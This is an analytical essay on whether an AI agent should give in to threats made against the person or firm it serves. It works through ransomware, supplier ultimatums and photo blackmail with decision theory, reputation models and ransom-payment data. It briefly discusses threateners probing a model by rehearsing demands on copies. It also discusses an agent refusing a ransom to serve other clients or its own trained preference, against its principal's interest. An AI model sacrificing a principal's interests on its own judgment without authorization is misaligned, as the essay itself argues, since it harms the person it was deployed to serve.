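# Whether an AI agent should yield to threats made against its principal

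## Threats delivered to an agent acting for someone else

AI agents are programs, most of them running on large language models, that act with some independence for a principal, which can be a person or an organization. They read and answer mail, pay invoices, manage files, book meetings and negotiate prices. Anyone who wants something from the principal can make the demand to the agent and back it with a threat against the principal. Whatever the agent does, even staying silent or passing the message on, may harm the principal. Whether it should yield is a version of an old question about blackmail and ransom, with more parties than usual.

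The threatener demands a concession, such as money, a contract term, access to a system or silence, and says what harm will follow a refusal. The agent is the AI system that receives the demand and can answer it. The principal is the person or organization the agent acts for, who suffers if the threatener carries out the threat. The provider is the company that trains the agent or offers it to many principals.

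Some providers use the word "principal" more broadly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, defines a principal as anyone on whose behalf the model acts and whose instructions it should weigh. That covers Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on the model, and the users of those products. The narrower sense is more useful for discussing threats, because the party giving the instructions and the party facing the harm can be different. For example, a business may deploy the assistant while a stranger threatens to release photographs of the business's customer.

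A coercive threat is a conditional promise of harm that the threatener would have no reason to inflict except to win the concession. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an example in which Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. The advertisements would hurt Bob and cost Alice money, and she would not otherwise run them. In ordinary trade, by contrast, each side ends up better off than it would have been otherwise, though it can be hard to say what would, or should, have happened otherwise, as Kiener explains when reviewing the philosophical debate in *Coercion*.

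### What delegation changes

Most writing on extortion considers only two parties. In the opening example of *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which extortion works, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can spend $500 to destroy everything Bob has, and she threatens to do it unless he pays her $1,000. If Bob refuses, on principle or because he thinks she is bluffing, he risks his own $10,000. If an agent answers for him, the agent makes the choice but Bob bears the loss. Bob may be entitled to take that risk himself, but it doesn't follow that his agent, or the company that trained the agent, may take it for him.

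Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a modest version of this arrangement in *Inter-Agent Influence* to test how AI agents pressure one another. Two assistants negotiate a meeting time for their respective users, and one of them has a tool for filing a lasting negative review of the other's user. The review would harm that user rather than the assistant receiving the threat. The threat can influence the assistant only because the assistant is supposed to look after its user's interests. Nobody would want an assistant that was indifferent to its user, even though it would be immune to this kind of coercion.

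A provider that trains a model to refuse threats disposes it to refuse on behalf of everyone it serves, whereas a person who refuses a blackmailer acts for herself and earns whatever reputation results. A threatener who learns how the model answers for one person therefore learns something about how it will answer for others. He may even be able to buy access to the model and rehearse the demand, though imperfectly, because the model's behavior also depends on its instructions and context in each deployment. The same model may also represent both sides of a dispute. Anthropic expects Claude to negotiate at times against an AI agent working for someone else, and notes that this agent could be another instance of Claude.

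If a reputation for refusing discourages threats, everyone the model serves benefits. But when someone makes a threat anyway and the model refuses, the threatened principal bears any resulting harm. Deciding whether to refuse therefore requires asking both whether refusal is wise overall and who may authorize it on behalf of someone who might bear that harm.

Anthropic wants Claude to take orders only from its principals and to treat instructions that arrive inside an email or a document as information. That is a sensible defense against outsiders who try to commandeer the agent, but it doesn't settle how the agent should respond to threats. People pay ransoms because someone would otherwise get hurt, not because the kidnapper has authority to give orders. An agent that disregards the order therefore still has to weigh the information that someone may be harmed.

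### Three cases

The first case is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A criminal group has encrypted a small firm's records and demands D = $200,000 for the key. The ransom note reaches the AI agent that manages the firm's systems and routine payments. If the firm refuses, it faces a further loss of L = $1,000,000 from downtime, lost records and departing customers. If it pays, it has a probability r = 0.6 of averting this loss, since the key may fail or the group may never send it. These figures are illustrative.

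*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on how AI systems can benefit or wrong people, lists ransomware as an example of coercion because it shuts people out of their own data unless they pay. Unusually, part of the harm has already happened by the time the demand arrives, so the criminals can present themselves as selling a key. Compared with the victim's position before the attack, the proposal is plainly a threat, because the criminals have no use for the locked files except to get paid.

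In another case, both sides have agents. A manufacturer's purchasing agent is settling a contract with the agent of its main supplier. The supplier's agent says that unless the manufacturer accepts a higher price today, with no counteroffers, the supplier will cut off deliveries that the production line depends on. Whether this is a coercive threat or only a hard bargain depends on whether the supplier has a reason to stop deliveries other than to force the price up. Unlike the small firm, which may never hear from a ransomware group again, the two companies will probably deal with each other again. A concession today may therefore shape next year's negotiation, and the manufacturer itself would bear the consequences.

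In the last case, a stranger writes to an address that a private person's AI assistant screens. He claims to hold private photographs of the user and says he will publish them unless he is paid by midnight. Publication would do harm that has no obvious price and that nobody can undo. Payment would secure only a promise, because the stranger could keep copies and demand more money later. The assistant also learns of the threat before the user does, so deciding when to tell the user is part of deciding how to respond.

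### Judging the act and judging the policy

An agent can reason about such cases in two ways. In act-level reasoning, the agent takes the ransom demand as given and chooses the response with the best consequences from that point on. For the small firm, paying has an expected cost of $600,000 and refusing a cost of $1,000,000, so on these figures the agent should pay.

Act-level reasoning can take long-term effects into account. If paying would mark the firm as an easy target, the agent should count later attacks among the consequences. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of a demand for $10,000, which may cost the victim much more than that if giving in encourages others to threaten her too. But act-level reasoning leaves out whatever the act can no longer affect, above all the fact that someone has already made this threat.

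Policy-level reasoning compares rules for responding to threats by their effects, including their influence on which threats people make. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) defines a policy as a map from observations to actions, and the agent selects the best map as a whole. "On receiving a ransom note, refuse" would be one entry in the map. The value of that entry depends both on the cases where a note arrives and the firm suffers for refusing, and on the cases where no note arrives because the criminals expected a refusal.

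The best-known theory behind act-level reasoning is causal decision theory (CDT). Under CDT, an agent should judge an act by what it would cause from the present situation onward. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, count CDT as one of the two leading theories of rational action but argue for a rival, functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out at length in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under FDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

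Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an accurate prediction of what an agent will do depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure, even if the prediction has already been made. Similarly, two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum, though no signal passes between them. When a CDT agent considers acting differently, it imagines changes to the act and its effects but holds the prediction fixed. An FDT agent imagines its procedure producing a different output, so the prediction changes too. The two theories agree when only the act's effects depend on the agent's decision. They disagree when other people respond to predictions of the agent's behavior, as a careful blackmailer does.

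Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a case they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once she starts the program, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim within 24 hours can stop it. She can predict perfectly whether the victim will pay, and because she doesn't want to incriminate herself for nothing, she starts the program only if she predicts payment. A CDT agent that finds the program running pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program. An FDT agent reasons that it will face the blackmail if its decision procedure favors paying, but almost certainly won't if the procedure favors refusing. It therefore refuses, and the blackmailer doesn't start the program.

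In this story refusing does the victim no harm, because the blackmailer never misjudges her victim. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a harder case, in which she makes a rare mistake. A man facing ruin can escape it by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and he knows that nothing similar will ever happen to him again. Under functional decision theory (FDT), he should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since the man is already being blackmailed and nothing he chooses now can change that. He grants that agents known to follow FDT are less likely to receive such threats, and he doubts that either side can refute the other from neutral premises.

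A provider training an AI agent, or a principal writing its instructions, can put much of this dispute aside because they choose before any threat arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a CDT agent would pay, before any blackmail, for the chance to bind itself to refuse. So the two theories can agree on which commitment to make in advance, and disagree about an agent that made none and has already been blackmailed. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime should take account of how its dispositions affect the threats it meets. Anthropic reasons similarly when it says that firm rules make most sense where, among other things, their absence would give people an incentive to manipulate the model, although it is discussing rules in general rather than ransom demands.

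A no-concession policy, a rule fixed in advance of refusing all coercive threats of a stated kind, can therefore appeal even to people who don't accept FDT. But threateners must learn of the policy and change their behavior, and someone must have the standing to impose it on whoever bears the loss if they don't. Both conditions are in doubt for the small firm. Once the note has arrived, refusing costs the firm $400,000 more on average than paying. Any deterrence that results mostly benefits other firms that use the same agent, many of which will never know they were spared an attack. Yet if the agent pays each time because paying is cheapest for the firm it is acting for, criminals may learn that its clients are good targets.

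There are five ways to set up the agent's response to threats. The agent can concede whenever that harms this particular principal least. It can follow a no-concession policy, so that people have less to gain from threatening those it serves. It can take a middle course, such as conceding only some of the time or adopting a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats toward something harmless to the principal. It can leave the choice to the principal, who bears the consequences. Or lawmakers can forbid certain concessions, whatever the principal or the provider would prefer.

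## The case for paying when it costs this principal least

On the act-level view, the agent of the small firm that received the ransom note need only compare two costs. Refusing costs L = $1,000,000. Paying costs the ransom plus the loss that remains if the payment doesn't work, or D + (1 − r)L. With D = $200,000 and r = 0.6, that is $200,000 + 0.4 × $1,000,000 = $600,000.

Paying is cheaper whenever rL, the loss the firm can expect a payment to avert, exceeds D. Here that means whenever r is above 0.2, so paying can be cheaper even if the firm thinks the criminals will probably cheat. A one-in-four chance of averting the loss is worth $250,000 to the firm, and the demand is $200,000. The larger the harm is relative to the demand, the less reliable the criminals' promise has to be. An agent that pays on these grounds only has to believe that the firm is better off, not that the criminals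 deserve the money or that the world is better for the payment.

### Schwarz's argument for paying

Schwarz gives an extreme case of this reasoning, in which a man can avert ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar and payment is certain to work. The only reason left to refuse is that blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse, which doesn't help a man who is already being blackmailed.

FDT's defenders claim that people who follow it do better overall, but Schwarz thinks this depends on what we compare. If two people are already being blackmailed in the same way, the one who pays loses a dollar and the one who refuses is ruined. The refuser comes out ahead only if we also count the occasions when nobody tried to blackmail her. Even then, her success depends on who else is around. Schwarz imagines someone who punishes followers of FDT by offering them worse choices than everyone else. In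 that case, an engineer would be wise not to build an agent that follows FDT. A more realistic example would be a ransomware gang that deliberately destroyed the files of every firm with a no-concession policy.

Schwarz would still have people refuse blackmail, but he would achieve this by changing what they care about. In his example, Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy is thinking of blackmailing him. If Donald is so proud that he would rather expose them both than submit, CDT recommends refusing because that is what he most wants to do, and Stormy has good reason to leave him alone.

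This works for Donald because the pride is his own. If a provider trained an AI agent with the same pride, the agent might let the small firm lose $1,000,000 to satisfy a preference that nobody at the firm shares. The firm could reasonably ask who had authorized that, just as it could if the agent had refused to pay because it followed FDT.

### The argument from loyalty

Another case for paying doesn't rest on any theory of rational choice. A lawyer who represents a hundred tenants against the same landlord could strengthen her bargaining position by rejecting some reasonable settlement offers and taking weak cases to court. Even if the other tenants got better offers as a result, those who lost in court would have good reason to complain, because each hired her to look after his own interests and she sacrificed them for other clients.

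An AI agent that refuses the ransom to deter attacks on others does something similar, since it in effect gives other firms an average of $400,000 of its client's money. Those firms may gain more than the client loses, but the money wasn't the agent's to give. Someone can accept this argument and still think FDT is the right theory for her own choices, because she can be willing to risk ruin for a policy and still object to her agent taking that risk for her.

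A loyal agent won't always favor paying, though. The firm's owner may prefer losing the files to funding criminals, in which case the agent should refuse. The agent should also consider any protection the firm itself gets from being known to refuse. But it should not make the firm bear a loss, without its agreement, to protect other people.

The argument is also harder to apply when the decision-maker serves many people. PowerSchool, a company that stores student records for schools, received a ransom demand in December 2024 after a hacker stole data from it. In a later letter to customers, PowerSchool (2025) said it had paid because it believed that was in the best interest of those customers and of the students and communities they serve. This is the loyalty argument, but PowerSchool was deciding for millions of people it had no practical way to ask.

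### Reputation and the chain-store paradox

A CDT agent counts later attacks on its principal among the effects of paying. Let F be the expected cost to the firm of the extra attacks that paying would cause. The firm should then pay only if rL exceeds D + F, which on our figures requires F to be below $400,000. If each extra attack would cost the firm $600,000, refusing would be the better choice only if paying caused, on average, more than two extra attacks for every three payments.

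The manufacturer expects to face the same supplier again, so F may well be large enough. Its agent might refuse and accept a week of lost production this year, because a supplier whose ultimatum has failed once is less likely to try another. This reasoning doesn't depend on FDT, since the refusal itself causes the later benefit.

The economist Reinhard Selten described a difficulty with this kind of reasoning in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain has a branch in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing store. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the rival earns 1 from other business. If the rival opens a store, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0. It seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest.

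But in the twentieth town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market there. The rival in the nineteenth town knows that the chain will share in the last town whatever happens in his. A price war against him would therefore deter nobody, so he expects the chain to share with him too. The same reasoning, which economists call backward induction, applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Every rival opens a store, and the chain earns 40 when it might have earned close to 100. Selten found no fault in the logic, but he admitted that in the chain's place he would still fight the early rivals.

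If we replace the rivals with threateners and the price wars with refusals, we get a problem for CDT agents. Suppose the manufacturer plans to close its production line in five years and will negotiate with the supplier once a year until then. If both sides know this, and each knows that the other reasons by CDT, the manufacturer's agent will give in every time that giving in costs less that year. A reputation for refusing is worthless in the final year because no negotiations follow, so the agent has no reason to protect it the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year.

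The induction breaks down easily, however. It requires a last round that everyone can identify in advance, which most business relationships don't have, and a threatener who is sure of what the other side prefers. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed in 1982 that a little doubt about those preferences can be enough to make deterrence work. If rivals think there is even a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, an ordinary chain benefits from fighting early to encourage that suspicion. So a CDT agent can often protect its principal's reputation in a long series of dealings.

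CDT gives no reason to refuse when the principal's own future isn't at stake. The small firm may never meet the same gang again, and other gangs may never hear whether it paid. The private person whose photographs a stranger holds is even closer to Schwarz's victim, except that she can't count on the stranger to keep his word.

### What a payment buys

In Schwarz's example, payment is certain to work, but real victims have to guess. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware Negotiation*, use a simple game to work out when an attacker who has been paid will restore the victim's files. Restoring them takes a little more effort than deleting them, so an attacker with no reputation to protect will delete them, and a victim who foresees this won't pay. An attacker with a reputation weighs that effort against the trust he would gain by restoring the files and the trust he would lose by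 deleting them. If he values trust enough, he restores the files, and the victim should pay any ransom she can afford that is less than her data are worth.

So the act-level case for paying a gang depends on the gang expecting to extort later victims. A gang about to disband is in the same position as the chain store in the twentieth town. In February 2024 a gang called BlackCat, or ALPHV, attacked Change Healthcare, a company that handles medical claims across the United States. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million, according to The Record's *UnitedHealth CEO confirms company paid $22 million ransom in heated Senate hearing*. According to Krebs on Security's *BlackCat Ransomware Group Implodes After Apparent $22M Payment by Change Healthcare* (2024), the hacker who claimed to have let BlackCat into the network complained that the gang had kept his share of the ransom, and said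 he still had the data. BlackCat then shut down.

Change Healthcare seems to have received at least a decryption key, although *Data allegedly from Change Healthcare ransomware attack raises more questions than answers* treats even this as an allegation. Recovery was still slow. Senators at the hearing said that providers had weeks of unprocessed claims and that restored systems were full of missing or inaccurate data. The chief executive explained that the attack had also locked the backups, and that engineers had built a new technical environment to be sure it was free of infection. We should therefore read r as the share of the loss we expect a payment to avert, rather than the chance that a key arrives. If a key arrives 60% of the time but saves only half of the loss, r is 0.3, and by paying, the small firm gains $100,000 instead of $400,000.

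Most of the figures on how often payment works come from companies that sell protection against ransomware. The figures are self-reported, and the sellers benefit if paying looks like a bad idea. Hiscox's *Cyber-attacks leave SMEs with hefty fines and uncertain futures* (2025) describes a survey the insurer commissioned of 5,750 businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Of those that had paid a ransom, 60% recovered all or part of their data. That figure happens to match our r of 0.6, but it is probably too high because it includes partial recoveries. In another Hiscox study, covered in TechRadar's *Bad news*, only 7% of firms got all their data back.

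Veeam, which sells backup software, reports worse outcomes in *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*. Only 10% of the organizations that paid recovered more than 90% of their data, and most recovered less than half. Average recovery could therefore be anywhere from about a tenth to about seven tenths, and recovering a given share of the data may not avert the same share of the loss. Veeam also reports that 69% of payers were attacked more than once, but without the same figure for organizations that refused to pay, we can't tell whether paying contributed.

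*The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organizations by the security company Sophos, found that 48% of those whose data attackers had encrypted paid the ransom and got data back. This number should not be used for r, because it is a share of all victims with encrypted data, and r concerns only those who pay.

The table shows how the small firm's position changes as r falls, with the demand still at $200,000 and the cost of refusing at $1,000,000.

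| r | Expected cost of paying | Saving compared with refusing | Highest ransom worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| 0.4 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 0.3 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| 0.2 | $1,000,000 | none | $200,000 |
| 0.1 | $1,100,000 | −$100,000 | $100,000 |

Repeat demands also make paying less attractive. In the Hiscox survey, attackers demanded more money from 31% of those who had paid. If the small firm faces a 31% chance of a second demand of the same size, and would pay it, the expected price rises to $262,000. Paying then makes sense only if r is above about 0.26. This threshold is still well below 0.6, so the agent should pay for a key on the more favorable estimates of recovery.

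#### Promises to delete stolen data

Many attackers also steal the victim's data and threaten to publish it, and some encrypt nothing. In return for payment, they promise to delete their copies. This promise is much weaker than the promise of a decryption key, because the victim can test a key within hours but can never confirm a deletion. Concern for reputation keeps a gang honest in the game of Zhang and colleagues, but it has little force here because nobody loses trust in a gang over copies they don't know it kept.

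The best evidence comes from LockBit, a ransomware group that attacked thousands of victims over four years. In February 2024, the British National Crime Agency announced in *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* that it had infiltrated the group's systems and found data belonging to victims who had paid. This is stronger evidence than any survey because investigators looked at the criminals' own machines, though the agency didn't say how many such victims it had found. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that many professional advisers had recommended paying LockBit. They assumed the group had a strong financial incentive to keep its word, and for years no visible evidence contradicted them.

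Coveware, a ransomware response firm owned by Veeam, gives a newer example. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a separate criminal group had kept samples of the data and the names of the victims. Earlier, after UnitedHealth Group paid a ransom over the attack on Change Healthcare, a group called RansomHub demanded a second payment to keep more than four terabytes of the company's data private, according to ITPro's *UnitedHealth Group admits to paying ransom after Change Healthcare cyber attack*. Even a gang that means to delete its copies can't guarantee that everyone else who handled the data will do the same.

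The hacker who stole PowerSchool's data demanded 30 bitcoins, then worth about $2.85 million, and threatened to leak data on more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers, according to Harder's *Ransom paid to hackers over Sask. school data is ‘no guarantee’*. PowerSchool paid, but in May 2025 someone used data from the same theft to demand money from several of the school districts it served. The company said it had always known the hacker might not delete the data, despite the assurances and evidence it had received. It had also offered two years of credit monitoring and identity protection to the people affected, which was sensible if it doubted the hacker's promise.

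The later demands don't prove that PowerSchool chose badly. If it had refused, the hacker might have published everything in January, and an agent should judge a decision by what was known at the time. But the next victim should consider the case when estimating how likely payment is to prevent further demands.

Suppose that $700,000 of the small firm's $1,000,000 loss comes from being locked out of its files and $300,000 from the exposure of its customers' data. If paying averts 60% of the first loss but only 10% of the second, it averts $450,000, and the firm should still pay $200,000. If the gang has stolen the data but not locked the files, the same payment averts only $30,000, and the firm should refuse. An agent that cares only about this firm's losses would refuse in that case without considering deterrence.

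Victims seem to be moving in the same direction. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients who faced a threat over stolen data alone paid. A few of the payments were very large, particularly those by law firms after a group called Silent Ransom took their clients' confidential records. This also fits the calculation, because when L is large enough, even an unreliable promise may be worth a large payment.

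Some victims pay to stay out of the news, but there is weak evidence that paying doesn't help. The researcher Max Smeets examined LockBit's records under the National Crime Agency's supervision and compared press coverage of 100 companies that had paid with coverage of 100 that had refused. He told Computer Weekly (*Streisand effect*) that the payers were more likely to get press coverage. They may have suffered more newsworthy attacks, and Smeets wants to do more work before relying on the result.

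#### The private photographs

The stranger who threatens to publish a user's photographs also promises to delete them if she pays. He would gain nothing by publishing them, so he may not carry out the threat if she refuses. Whether she should pay depends on how much paying would lower the chance of publication. If she would give $50,000 to prevent publication and he wants $2,000, paying makes sense when it lowers that chance by more than four percentage points, which is a small reduction to expect even from a blackmailer's promise.

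But the blackmailer can demand more money later. If each payment carries a 90% chance of another demand for $2,000, and the principal keeps paying, she should expect to spend $20,000 in total. To be worth $20,000, the payments would have to lower the chance of publication by more than 40 percentage points. An agent that counts only tonight's $2,000 would be wrong even by the standards of act-level reasoning, because a foreseeable demand next month is an effect of paying tonight.

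### Counter-offers and delay

So far the agent has had only two choices, but ransomware gangs usually haggle. In the bargaining model of Zhang and colleagues, the victim and the attacker take turns naming a price. Each round destroys some of what a key could still save, so the victim has a reason to settle early. When the attacker makes an offer, he can add the losses the victim would avoid by accepting it, but when the victim makes one, she can hold the price down to what he expects to get by waiting. Over a long negotiation, he ends up charging for the losses from about every second round. If losses accumulate slowly and he is willing to keep bargaining, the opening price comes to about half of the total loss.

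As a rule of thumb, then, the victim should immediately accept any demand below half of the loss that a key would avert. The model assumes that the attacker always restores the files after payment. If they do so only with probability r, the expected loss averted falls to rL, and the small firm should accept the $200,000 demand immediately when r is above 0.4, because half of rL is then more than the demand. Between 0.2 and 0.4, paying in full would still benefit the firm, but it should try to negotiate a lower price. Below 0.2 the demand is too high, though a smaller payment could still be better than refusing. At r = 0.15, for instance, a $120,000 settlement would leave the firm $30,000 better off on average than refusing.

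Actual discounts are often modest. In the 2026 Sophos survey, 51% of the organizations that gave both figures paid less than the original demand, 30% paid the demand and 18% paid more. Those with revenue under $50 million typically paid 95% of the demand. For our firm that would save $10,000, so if downtime costs $20,000 a day, haggling is worthwhile only if it takes less than half a day. A skilled negotiator might do better, since these figures include victims who never tried to negotiate. In the previous year's survey, 71% of those who paid less did so by negotiating, either themselves or with outside help (Sophos, 2025).

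Negotiators can also get worse terms if they reveal too much about their position. Smeets found that some of LockBit's victims opened by saying they were desperate and had no backups, and that others sent the gang their insurance documents to show how much they could pay. An AI agent with access to the firm's files could easily make the same mistake while trying to be helpful. Zhang and colleagues propose a cryptographic procedure in which each side enters its limit and a shared computation sets the ransom amount without revealing either limit to the other side. The gang would have to agree to use it.

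Waiting can be better than either paying or refusing when it gives the agent useful information. In the Sophos survey, 66% of the organizations with encrypted data used backups to restore them. Suppose there is an even chance that the small firm's backups work, and that if they do, it can recover for $100,000 without a key. Refusing outright then costs an average of $550,000. Paying at once costs $420,000, because the firm can still turn to the backups if payment fails. But if the agent can test the backups in a day, losing $20,000 in business, and then pays only if they don't work, the average cost falls to $370,000.

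A victim loses even less by delaying when the threat is only to publish, since its losses don't grow while the two sides talk. According to Smeets, LockBit's hackers might take a few weeks of silence as a sign that the attack had done little damage, and settle for less. Police may also recover decryption keys while a victim waits. When the National Crime Agency broke into LockBit's systems, it obtained more than 1,000 keys and offered to help victims use them, although a firm whose business has stopped can't count on a police operation.

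In the case of the photographs, the assistant has only until midnight. It can still ask the stranger to prove that he has them, much as ransomware gangs decrypt a couple of files for free to show that their keys work. If he can't, that suggests he is bluffing, and the user hasn't paid anything to find out. The assistant can also tell the user before the deadline, since she may know whether such photographs exist and how much she would mind other people seeing them.

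## The case for refusing as a standing policy

Refusing the ransom costs the small firm $400,000 more on average than paying it. A no-concession policy is worth that extra cost only if it prevents enough threats.

### How much deterrence a policy needs

Suppose that gangs attack a firm whose agent pays a_P times a year on average, and a firm whose agent refuses a_R times a year. Each attack costs the payer D + (1 − r)L, as before, and costs the refuser L. Refusing is the cheaper policy when a_R × L is less than a_P × (D + (1 − r)L), which is to say when

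a_R / a_P < (D + (1 − r)L) / L

For the small firm, the right-hand side is $600,000 / $1,000,000, or 0.6. The policy is therefore worth having only if refusers suffer more than 40% fewer attacks than payers.

That 40% is r − D/L, the probability that payment works minus the price as a share of the loss. If this difference is negative, as it was for the gang that had stolen data but locked no files, the agent should refuse even if refusing deters no future threats. If it is positive, paying is cheaper in the single case, and a refusal policy saves money only if it prevents more than that share of threats.

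This leaves out the harm, H, that attackers do before they ask for anything. By the time the ransom note arrives, the firm has lost some business and has to hire investigators and rebuild machines, and it can't recover these costs by paying. The firm bears H whether or not it pays, so H matters only to the choice of policy, where deterring an attack avoids H as well. If H is $500,000, each attack costs a payer $1,100,000 and a refuser $1,500,000. The critical ratio rises to 1,100/1,500, about 0.73, so refusal only has to cut attacks by about 27%.

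| r | Cut in threats needed if H = 0 | Cut needed if H = $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 7% |
| 0.2 | none | none |

The condition is hardest to meet where payment is cheap and reliable and the harm is very large. Suppose a hospital stands to lose $10 million, the demand is still $200,000, and the gang keeps its word 95% of the time. Leaving H aside, refusal would have to prevent 93% of attacks to meet it.

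D may not stay at $200,000, though. A gang that knows the small firm's agent will pay whenever rL exceeds D can raise its demand to just under $600,000. Paying then costs the firm almost as much as refusing, so even slight deterrence would make refusal the better policy. If bargaining brings the demand down to half the averted loss, as in the model of Zhang and colleagues, the firm pays $300,000, and refusal has to cut threats by 30% to do as well as paying. An agent that openly follows the act-level rule may therefore lose much of what the rule was supposed to save.

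Refusal might reduce threats for two reasons: threateners can learn from how a target behaved in the past, or they can predict how it will behave. How much it reduces them is an empirical question.

### Reputation

Selten's chain store can deter its rivals once they have a little doubt about what it prefers. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, worked out how much doubt is enough. In their version, the chain earns more than 1 if a rival stays away, 0 if it shares the market and −1 if it fights. The rival gets 0 by staying away. If he enters, he gains b (between 0 and 1) when the chain shares and loses 1 − b when it fights. There is also a small probability that the chain is an unusual one that gains by fighting. The rivals can't see which kind of chain they face, but they can revise their estimates by watching what it does.

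The early rivals expect even an ordinary chain to fight, so they stay out. A rival stays out when he thinks the probability of an unusual chain is above b^n, where n is the number of rivals left, including him. This threshold becomes tiny as n grows. If b = 1/2 and the initial probability is 10%, the threshold is about 6% with four rivals left, so the next one stays out, but with three left it is 12.5% and he enters. In a series of 20 rivals, the first 17 stay out. If the initial probability is only 1%, the first 14 still do.

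Entering a market corresponds to making a threat, and sharing the market corresponds to conceding. On these figures, a manufacturer that negotiates with its supplier once a year for 20 years would face no ultimatum in the first 17 years, and so have nothing to refuse, even though the supplier is 90% sure that the manufacturer would rather give in each time.

The reputation is fragile, however. In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson describe, one concession convinces every later rival that the chain is an ordinary one. They admit that this belief is somewhat arbitrary, but their result does require that a concession seriously damage the reputation. Such a reputation would be hard to keep for an AI agent whose answers vary from one run to the next.

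*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches a similar result with an assumption that fits AI agents better. An established firm always loses by fighting in any single market, but its rivals think there is a small probability that it follows a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. Few people would suspect a chain of stores of following such a rule, but anyone who threatens a principal through an AI agent has good reason to wonder whether somebody gave the agent one. Even as the suspicion shrinks toward zero, fighting still has some deterrent effect. The paper also finds that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it, so a firm will bear higher costs to build one if it expects many challengers and cares about the distant future.

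They add that if the series of challengers never ends, it is easy to find an equilibrium in which the firm credibly threatens to fight. But there are many other equilibria, so the theory shows only that refusal can deter threats.

A reputation for refusing can deter later threateners only if they learn that the agent refused. A gang that publishes a victim's data after a refusal also makes the refusal public, but payments are easier to hide. An agent that refuses only to protect its reputation should therefore pay when it can do so secretly, and a clever threatener will offer to keep the payment secret.

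### Threats that depend on a prediction

An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) can have reason to refuse to yield to a threat even if nobody will learn of the refusal and no other threat will follow. It matters to this agent whether the threatener chose his target by predicting the agent's answer.

In Schwarz's story of Donald and Stormy, suppose that paying costs Donald 1, refusing costs him 9, and he loses nothing if Stormy leaves him alone. Stormy predicts his answer correctly with probability p, and blackmails him only if she predicts that he will pay. If Donald is a payer, she blackmails him with probability p, so he loses p on average. If he is a refuser, she blackmails him only when she predicts wrongly, so he loses 9(1 − p) on average. Refusing is better when 9(1 − p) is less than p, that is, when p is above 0.9. At 95% accuracy the refuser loses 0.45 and the payer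 0.95. At 80% accuracy the refuser loses 1.8 and the payer 0.8, so an FDT agent would pay.

Stormy threatens refusers (1 − p)/p times as often as payers, and the ratio condition requires that figure to be below 1/9. For the small firm it must be below 0.6, so the gang's predictions need to be right just over 62.5% of the time, or about 58% if H is $500,000. Refusing can work for the firm with a less accurate predictor than Donald needs, because paying a ransomware gang is expensive and often fails, whereas Donald's payment always works and costs a ninth of the harm.

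In Mechanical Blackmail the payment is a thousandth of the harm, so the predictor has to be very good indeed. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who always targets people who would pay and mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability 0.09%. A refuser then loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000. An FDT agent refuses with the letter in its hand, even though it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that it is about to lose $1,000,000. If the error rate is above 0.1%, it pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the agent would pay, which must be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing costs only $110 on average.)

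So FDT sometimes allows giving in, and it doesn't favor refusing a threatener who made no prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast predictors with a disease that merely accompanies a behavior. In their example, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. An agent who enjoys smoking may as well smoke, because whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on her decision.

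A gang that attacks every computer with a certain flaw is like the lesion, because it would have attacked the small firm whatever the firm's agent was going to answer. So a_R equals a_P, and the firm should pay under both FDT and CDT. The same is true of the private photographs if the stranger wrote to everyone whose pictures he had stolen. A gang that studies a firm's accounts and insurance before choosing it is closer to a predictor, but it may be predicting what the firm can afford rather than what its agent will answer.

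### One model, many principals

A human victim can usually treat her decision about a threat as a single act. But when one model serves a thousand firms, each of its responses is almost a policy, because people making threats can use it to predict how the model will respond to others.

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that computer programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict. This strengthens both reasons for refusing. A threatener who can test a demand on a copy of the model may well predict its response with more than the 62.5% accuracy that the small firm needs. The model's reputation also becomes more valuable as more clients rely on it.

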